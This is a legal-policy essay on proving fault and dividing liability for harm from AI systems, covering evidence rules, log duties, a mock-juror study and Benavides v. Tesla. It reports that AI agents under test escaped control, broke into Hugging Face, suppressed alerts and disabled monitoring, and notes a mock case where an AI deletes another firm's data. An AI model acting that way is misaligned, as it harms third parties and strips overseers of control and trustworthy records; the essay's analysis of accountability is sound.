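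Rerunning a system comes closer to what the law requires. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) presents a tool that regenerates one step of a failed run many times and measures how often the outcome changes. Where several steps interact, the tool uses Shapley values to divide the effect among them. Its designers have tested it only on artificial failures with known causes. A rerun also requires the model that gave the original answer, so a developer that updates its model every month and deletes the old versions may be destroying the best evidence about those versions.

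Tracing an error to a component doesn't establish which company is responsible for that component. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols for AI agents can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the action. It proposes a register that ties each agent to a legal person. The register would let a victim identify whom to sue, but it wouldn't show whether that person was at fault, and it would help little with unregistered agents.

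### A model's origins and its training data

Investigators can also test whether one model derives from another. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 600 small models, with at most 4 billion parameters each. When their method flagged a model as derived from another, it was right 90 to 95 percent of the time, and it found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models. Such a test could help the patient show whose open-weight model the fine-tuner had started from. It could not show which of three models answered the nurse, because it detects whether models are related, not which one produced a particular answer.

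Tracing an answer back to training data is harder. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) estimated which documents most affected the outputs of models with up to 52 billion parameters. The influence was usually spread over many documents, so a wrong dose may have no single source. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches trillions of words and word fragments within seconds for passages that match an answer exactly. A match does not prove that the passage caused the answer, and the search needs the full training data, which most leading developers keep secret.

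The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A model's written reasoning may therefore not be the simpler record of why it acted that it once seemed to be.

### Disclosure and presumptions in Europe

Claimants in most of continental Europe have much less access to an opponent's documents than they would under American discovery. Article 9 of the EU's Product Liability Directive narrows the gap by letting a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It can also require a party to present evidence in a form that others can easily understand, which would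 help if a developer disclosed a million lines of test output.

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but requires courts to presume some of what she would otherwise have to prove.

- A court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
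- A court presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- A court presumes a defect, causation or both if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. If the integrator refused to hand over the chatbot's instructions, the court would presume that the chatbot was defective. It would probably presume causation too, since an overdose is a typical result of a chatbot that confirms wrong doses. The third presumption matters most against the developer, because the Directive's recitals give the inner workings of an AI system as an example of something a claimant should not have to explain.

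These rules apply to claims against manufacturers and certain other firms that supply a product, so they do not help the patient prove that the clinic, as a user, was careless. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have helped her by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had influenced the system's output. She would still have had to prove that the output caused her injury. Without that directive, national law governs how she proves fault.

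### Logs that nobody kept

A disclosure order is useless if no one kept the relevant records. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a suitable period of at least six months. A system that lacks legally required logging may also be presumed defective under the Product Liability Directive, whose recitals mention this case.

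The logging duty will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and it has two gaps. First, a firm that deletes its logs after six months may have none left when a claim arrives. Under the Product Liability Directive, a victim generally has three years to sue from when she knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and who was liable. Second, for most high-risk systems, the Act describes the purposes of the logs but does not require firms to keep whole conversations. In Chen and colleagues' tests, removing the inputs from an otherwise complete record cut the rate of correctly identified steps from 30 to 19 percent, so a log that satisfies the law could still be a poor guide to what went wrong.

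When records are missing, courts can assume they were unfavorable to the party that should have kept them, which lawyers call drawing an adverse inference. In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge tell a jury to assume this about lost electronic records only if a party intended to deprive its opponent of them. The duty to preserve records also begins only when a party should expect a lawsuit. An integrator that never recorded which model answered, as in the third variant, would usually avoid an adverse inference.

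English judges can be less forgiving where the defendant had a duty to make the record. *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010) concerned a seaman's hearing loss. His employer should have measured the noise on its ships but had not, so nobody could prove how loud it had been. The Court of Appeal held that a defendant that creates such a gap in the evidence by breaching its duty risks having the court find the facts against it. This approach suits AI well, provided the law first establishes who must keep logs. A court could reasonably expect logs from a business selling a chatbot to clinics, but perhaps not from a hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned model.

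### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine that would make it easier for a claimant to reach a jury. A judge will normally dismiss a negligence claim if the claimant offers no evidence that the defendant was careless. Under the doctrine, clearly flawed behavior by the model would be enough evidence. The jury could then find the developer liable, but would not have to.

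Many states already have a rule like this for defective products. Both rules resemble *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that ordinarily happens because someone was careless.

Ramakrishnan suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. Under the first, a model malfunctions if it acts much as a human agent would and does something that would be seriously unlawful for a human, such as a crime or an intentional tort. Under the second, it malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation of its users or of third parties. The overdose meets the second definition because nurses clearly expect a medical chatbot not to approve ten times the usual dose. It doesn't meet the first because a pharmacist who confirmed the wrong dose by mistake would have been careless but would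 not have committed an intentional tort.

The doctrine would also reduce the need for expert witnesses, who may be hard to find. Many of the people who understand frontier models used to work for the companies that build them, and Ramakrishnan supposes that many still own shares in those companies. Independent testing organizations depend on the same companies for access to models. These ties give such experts good reason not to testify for an injured patient.

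Ramakrishnan takes seriously the objection that claimants who can rely on a malfunction will stop seeking internal documents, so the public will learn less about how companies handle risk. But he considers it morally doubtful to make a person with a good claim bear extra cost and uncertainty so that others can learn from her lawsuit. He also expects most claimants to keep seeking the documents, because proof of especially bad conduct can bring punitive damages and larger awards for pain and suffering.

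A court could go further and make the developer prove that it took reasonable care. Hilbert proposes something close to this. If a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, he would presume it defective unless the company shows that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Foreseeable harm seems too broad a condition for a medical chatbot, since nearly any injury from a wrong answer is foreseeable. The presumption would apply in almost every case, including those where the chatbot gave a defensible answer to a difficult question. Requiring a plain malfunction before the presumption applies would exclude many of those cases.

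### California's complaint against OpenAI

A lawsuit that California filed on November 16, 2026 shows how unequal access to information can be, even when the plaintiff is a state. It concerns the July intrusion into Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

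If those figures are right, the public did not know about roughly two-thirds of the incidents. Some of these may have harmed no outsider, but a business that was harmed by one of the others might not have known whom to sue.

California learned the larger number because an attorney general, unlike most private claimants, can issue subpoenas before filing a lawsuit. Even so, the state says in its complaint that OpenAI provided only some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and it accuses the company of thwarting the investigation.

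OpenAI disputes this account. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company said it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published a separate independent one, notified the affected organizations, and created a framework for disclosing further incidents. OpenAI also said it had cooperated constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. It objected that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

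Disclosure alone is not enough, because a company can't disclose an incident it hasn't noticed. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. The complaint also says OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If an agent can interfere with its own monitoring, a court should give more weight to records the agent could not reach, such as those of the victim or a cloud provider.

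The state is suing for unfair business practices and public nuisance. It seeks court orders, restitution, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation, so the case will not settle how to divide damages between firms. A private victim of a similar intrusion would be a good candidate for Ramakrishnan's doctrine. Breaking into another company's computers is a crime when a person does it, so an AI system doing it would count as a malfunction under his first definition. The victim could get the case to a jury without first learning what happened in the developer's tests.

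### Whether the best record-keeper pays for everyone

Firms can object that rules like these punish the wrong party. A developer that documents every test creates evidence that claimants can use against it, while a competitor that keeps no records avoids this. This is a fair complaint about liability in general. Ramakrishnan warns that lawsuits can discourage companies from testing their products at all, because the results may show that they knew of a danger. He also notes that a victim will find it harder to prove which model an attacker used if the developer released the weights openly than if the model ran through an API that logged its use, so the riskier form of release leaves the developer less exposed to liability in this respect.

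Presumptions can reverse that incentive. The invented figures below show a developer's chance of losing a case, depending on whether it kept records of its testing and which side has the burden of proof.

| Developer | Patient must prove carelessness: records kept | Patient must prove carelessness: no records | Developer must prove care: records kept | Developer must prove care: no records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
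| Careful | 5% | 10% | 10% | 70% |
| Careless | 80% | 20% | 90% | 85% |

When the patient has the burden of proof, a careless developer can cut its chance of losing from 80 to 20 percent by keeping no records. When the developer has the burden, keeping no records hardly helps a careless firm and badly hurts a careful one. A careful firm with good records then loses 10 percent of the time, instead of 5 percent under the ordinary rule. That disadvantage adds up over many cases, but the objection still has the main effect backward, because the firms that lose most are those that cannot show what they did.

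The complaint that the richest party will pay is stronger. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. He could not say who had hurt him, so the Supreme Court of California allowed the trial court to infer that all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him were careless. At a later trial none of them could explain the injury, and the judge held them all liable. If a court treated an AI supply chain the same way, the overdose patient could collect full damages from the wealthiest firm that failed to clear itself.

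That firm might have been unable to clear itself because somebody else held the evidence. The integrator has never seen the developer's training records, and the developer may never have seen the fine-tuner's data. The doctors and nurses in *Ybarra*, by contrast, had worked together on the same patient. A small integrator is especially vulnerable because it may be unable to afford an expert or get a large supplier to cooperate. It could lose to the patient under a presumption and then lose its contribution claim against the developer for lack of proof.

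Courts should tie each presumption to the evidence that a party controls or should have kept. If the developer could not produce its test results, the court would presume that it had not tested adequately, but would presume nothing about the dose check. A fine-tuner would have to account for how its training affected the warnings, and an integrator for its instructions and logs. The same presumptions should apply when the firms sue one another for contribution, so that a developer that had lost its test results could not defeat the integrator's claim by arguing that nobody can prove what the tests showed.

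This would not protect a rich firm from paying a bankrupt firm's share under joint and several liability. The rule on insolvency would put that share on the rich firm even if every fact were certain.

Legislators could also directly penalize developers for failing to gather or disclose information. Ramakrishnan suggests they consider damages beyond ordinary compensation when a developer that has wrongfully injured someone failed to discover and disclose the incident, or failed to hire competent independent investigators. He doubts that such measures would fully offset developers' incentive to stay ignorant.

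## How jurors divide blame

Jurors in the overdose case would still have to turn the evidence into percentages of blame, however good it was. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how people do this in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, published in November. They preregistered their predictions and methods, then recruited 199 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant acted as a juror in two of four invented cases, all with a loss of $100,000.

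- A fan posts fake recordings of an influencer's voice, and a scammer uses one to persuade her husband that someone has kidnapped her.
- A man with a kidney condition follows an AI diet plan, adds a fast that a friend suggested, and ends up in the hospital.
- An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to a chatbot, which later reproduces long excerpts for strangers.
- An AI system, told to fix a restaurant's slow website, deletes another store's data from a shared server.

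Participants first learned a simplified version of negligence law, in which fault requires carelessness, but-for causation and foreseeable harm. They then divided the fault in each case by percentage three times. In the first round, they could assign it to the victim, the user, the AI system or the deployer, which here means the company that both developed and ran the system. Before the second round, the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault. Before the third, the researchers explained how the percentages would translate into money.

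### Blaming the machine

In the first round, 36 percent of participants gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. They did so mostly where the company had helped cause the harm. Participants gave the system some of the fault in about 40 percent of answers about the novel and 37 percent about the deleted data, but only 16 percent about the fake recordings and 10 percent about the diet.

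Some jurors treated the system as an independent actor. One gave it 65 percent of the fault for deleting the data without asking anyone, and put no separate blame on the company. Another gave it 35 percent but added that the system could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it. Jurors' belief that everyday AI has a mind was only weakly correlated with how they divided blame, at about 0.1.

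Earlier experiments suggest that how much people blame a machine depends heavily on what it is compared with. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated an AI as more blameworthy than its user when the user set a harmless goal and the AI chose a harmful way to reach it. Findings on cars are mixed. Nguyen and colleagues report that Awad's team found that people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when both made mistakes, whereas Franklin's team found that people blamed automated drivers more.

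Blaming a party is also different from thinking it should pay. Lima's team found that people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines, but expected developers to pay more. A juror who blames the chatbot may therefore be willing to make its developer pay, if asked who should pay rather than who is to blame.

### Two measures of blame leakage

A verdict form has no line for the AI system, so a juror who blames it must assign that share of the blame to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues measure "blame leakage," which occurs when the share goes to the victim or the user instead of the deployer.

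In the first round, three participants each assigned 10 percent of the blame for the leaked novel to the victim, 40 percent to the deployer, 35 percent to the user and 15 percent to the AI system. The absolute leakage measure is based on the assumption that the deployer should absorb the AI system's whole 15 percent, much as an employer answers for an employee. That would raise the deployer's share to 55 percent and leave the other two unchanged, so any increase in the victim's or user's share counts as leakage.

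Proportional leakage allows for a juror who scales up the other shares until they total 100. Dividing each share by 0.85 gives about 12, 47 and 41, and a victim's or user's share counts as leakage only if it is larger than its scaled figure. Courts usually scale shares this way when they reallocate the share of a party that cannot pay.

The table shows the three participants' second-round answers. The last two columns, which are not part of the experiment, show what the victim would collect if the user had no money.

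| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User | Leakage | Collected, several liability | Collected, joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | None | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 99 | 12% | 47% | 41% | Absolute only | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 33 | 25% | 30% | 45% | Both kinds | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Across all the cases, ignoring very small changes, absolute leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI system, or 73 percent. The extra fault went only to the user in 31 answers, only to the victim in 23, and to both in 17. Proportional leakage occurred in 26 of 95 answers, or 27 percent. (Two participants' answers had given the AI system all the fault, which leaves nothing to scale.)

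The lower figure, 27 percent, is better evidence that removing the AI system makes jurors harsher on victims and users. Participant 99 kept everyone's relative share the same because "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". This counts as leakage only if the deployer should absorb all the blame assigned to the AI system, which participants were never told. No comparison group repeated the exercise with the AI system still on the list, so even the 27 percent may partly reflect participants changing their minds for other reasons.

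If the law is meant to hold deployers responsible for their systems, the simplest remedy may be for judges to tell jurors so. One participant reached this view unprompted, writing that if a machine cannot be accountable, "its creator should bear the burden".

### The moral crumple zone

When blame moves to the user, the pattern resembles one that *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes in accidents with older kinds of automation. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology's reputation much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

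One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. News reports focused on the pilots' confused reaction, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

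Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that the story became public only after months of inquiries had identified the manufacturer's error. The nurse in the overdose case is in a weaker position than those technicians because she could have looked up the dose.

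Elish was writing about public perceptions, not legal liability, and a few famous accidents cannot show how common the pattern is. Experiments give it some support. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people held a human more responsible for a bad outcome when the human's teammate was an AI system than when it was another person. People could still blame an AI more than its user, since working with an AI can increase a person's blame without making it the larger share. The effect was modest among the mock jurors, who gave the user more than a proportional share in 16 of 95 answers (17 percent).

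The effect on compensation depends on who the user is. In the first variant of the overdose, the jury gave the fine-tuner 50 percent of the fault, the integrator 30, and the developer and the clinic 10 each. Suppose a juror would rather give the chatbot 20 percent and the others 40, 24, 8 and 8, in the same order. If the chatbot's share moves to the nurse, the clinic has 28 percent and owes $280,000 instead of $100,000.

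Under several liability, the patient gains from this, collecting $600,000 instead of $500,000, because the clinic can pay and the fine-tuner is bankrupt. Shifting blame to the user hurts victims when the user is a private person with little money, but when the user is a hospital or clinic, it is mainly unfair to that business and its staff.

### Whether jurors change the facts to suit the rule

For the third round, Nguyen and colleagues taught about two-thirds of the participants a rule with a threshold. Some groups learned that a deployer becomes liable for the user's share as well as its own when the deployer's fault reaches a threshold, which was 1 percent or 51 percent depending on the group. Other groups learned that a victim loses all compensation when the victim's own fault reaches 1 percent or 50 percent, again depending on the group. The other participants learned only rules under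 which payments change gradually with fault. A calculator on the screen showed what each division would mean in dollars.

Anyone who wanted to help the victim could therefore do so by moving a few points, but hardly anyone did. In the group that had learned about a threshold, 10 of 258 answers (3.9 percent) crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3 percent) in the group that had not. Nine of the ten changes favored the victim. Combining the four rules, the researchers estimate that learning about a threshold made a result favorable to the victim 3.9 percentage points more likely, with a margin of error from 0.3 to 7.6. None of the rules had a clear effect by itself.

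The few who crossed the threshold did not admit that they did so to affect compensation. One reduced the victim's share from 50 to 49 percent, which restored his compensation, but repeated the same reasons as before. Another raised the deployer's share from 10 to exactly 51 percent by assuming that the company had led the user to believe the novel would be safe, which the case description never suggested. A judge reading those explanations would have trouble telling whether they had changed their minds or adjusted the shares to affect compensation.

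Real trials may well produce more of this. The researchers reminded participants of their earlier answers, which probably encouraged consistency. They also did not reveal who could afford to pay, whereas jurors would recognize the name of a large AI company. The test was also weak for the rule that bars any victim who is at all at fault from recovering damages, because only 23 percent of the relevant answers started within the range the researchers had chosen for testing it.

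### A proposed exception for joint liability

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators should apply joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and unintentionally cause an indivisible harm. Defendants in Nevada and Oregon generally owe only their own shares, but both states already make similar exceptions for some kinds of pollution.

The experiment offers some reassurance that jurors would not invent a little fault for a blameless company so that the victim could collect everything from it. In 58 answers, participants had given the deployer no fault before they learned about joint liability, and only two then changed their minds.

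As the table of the three participants shows, the exception would largely undo the harm when blame shifts to a user who cannot pay. It would not help in the 23 answers in which blame shifted only to the victim. It also would not help if jurors blamed the machine and cleared the company completely, because a party without fault owes nothing under either rule. Telling jurors that the company is responsible for what its system does would address both problems more directly.

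The participants were not typical jurors. All had at least a bachelor's degree and had passed a reading test on the law. Each read one paragraph per case and decided alone, without hearing from witnesses or lawyers. Deliberation might correct some odd verdicts, or it might lead the others to adopt one confident juror's view.

The experiment's greatest limitation for supply chains is that it treated the developer and the deployer as one company, so it doesn't show how jurors would divide fault among a developer, a fine-tuner and an integrator. The researchers reason that developers and deployers can divide the loss between themselves by contract, but a company would recover little under a contract with a bankrupt fine-tuner.

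Participants who divided fault among the parties also said whether each party should have prevented the harm and whether it could have. When one party ranked above another on these answers, participants gave it at least as much fault in 84 percent of comparisons, against 58 percent if the shares had been shuffled at random. But when participants gave identical answers for two parties, the parties' shares were within 10 points of each other only 37 percent of the time, against 27 percent at random. People seem much better at ranking fault than at measuring it, which is a good reason to trust a jury's ranking of the parties more than the percentages it assigns.

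### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known real division of fault between a person and an automated system comes from Florida. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

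In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled. The compensatory damages came to about $129 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla owes only a third of that, which Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks down as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The plaintiffs cannot collect McGee's share, roughly $86 million, from Tesla, so they bear whatever his settlement did not cover.

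The victims' innocence mattered a great deal. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the drivers themselves. In most states, a driver who was 67 percent at fault would have recovered nothing.

McGee, the driver, had far more control than the operators Elish describes, although assigning two-thirds of the blame to the nearest human looks like a moral crumple zone. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026). The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, used a camera to check that drivers were paying attention, and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. A jury could reasonably accept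 those arguments and still think the driver's conduct was worse.

The percentages mattered less than the punitive damages. The jury ordered Tesla alone to pay another $200 million, so a company with a third of the fault owes about $243 million, nearly twice the whole compensatory loss. The Washington Legal Foundation objects in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that this makes no sense when the driver was primarily responsible. That argument is weak by itself, because punitive damages depend on how bad a defendant's own conduct was, and a company can be reckless even if someone else was more to blame. Tesla separately denies that it was reckless, and the Chamber stresses that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

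Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment or at least cap the punitive award at three times the compensatory damages. The cap would reduce the punitive award to about $128 million and Tesla's total to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.
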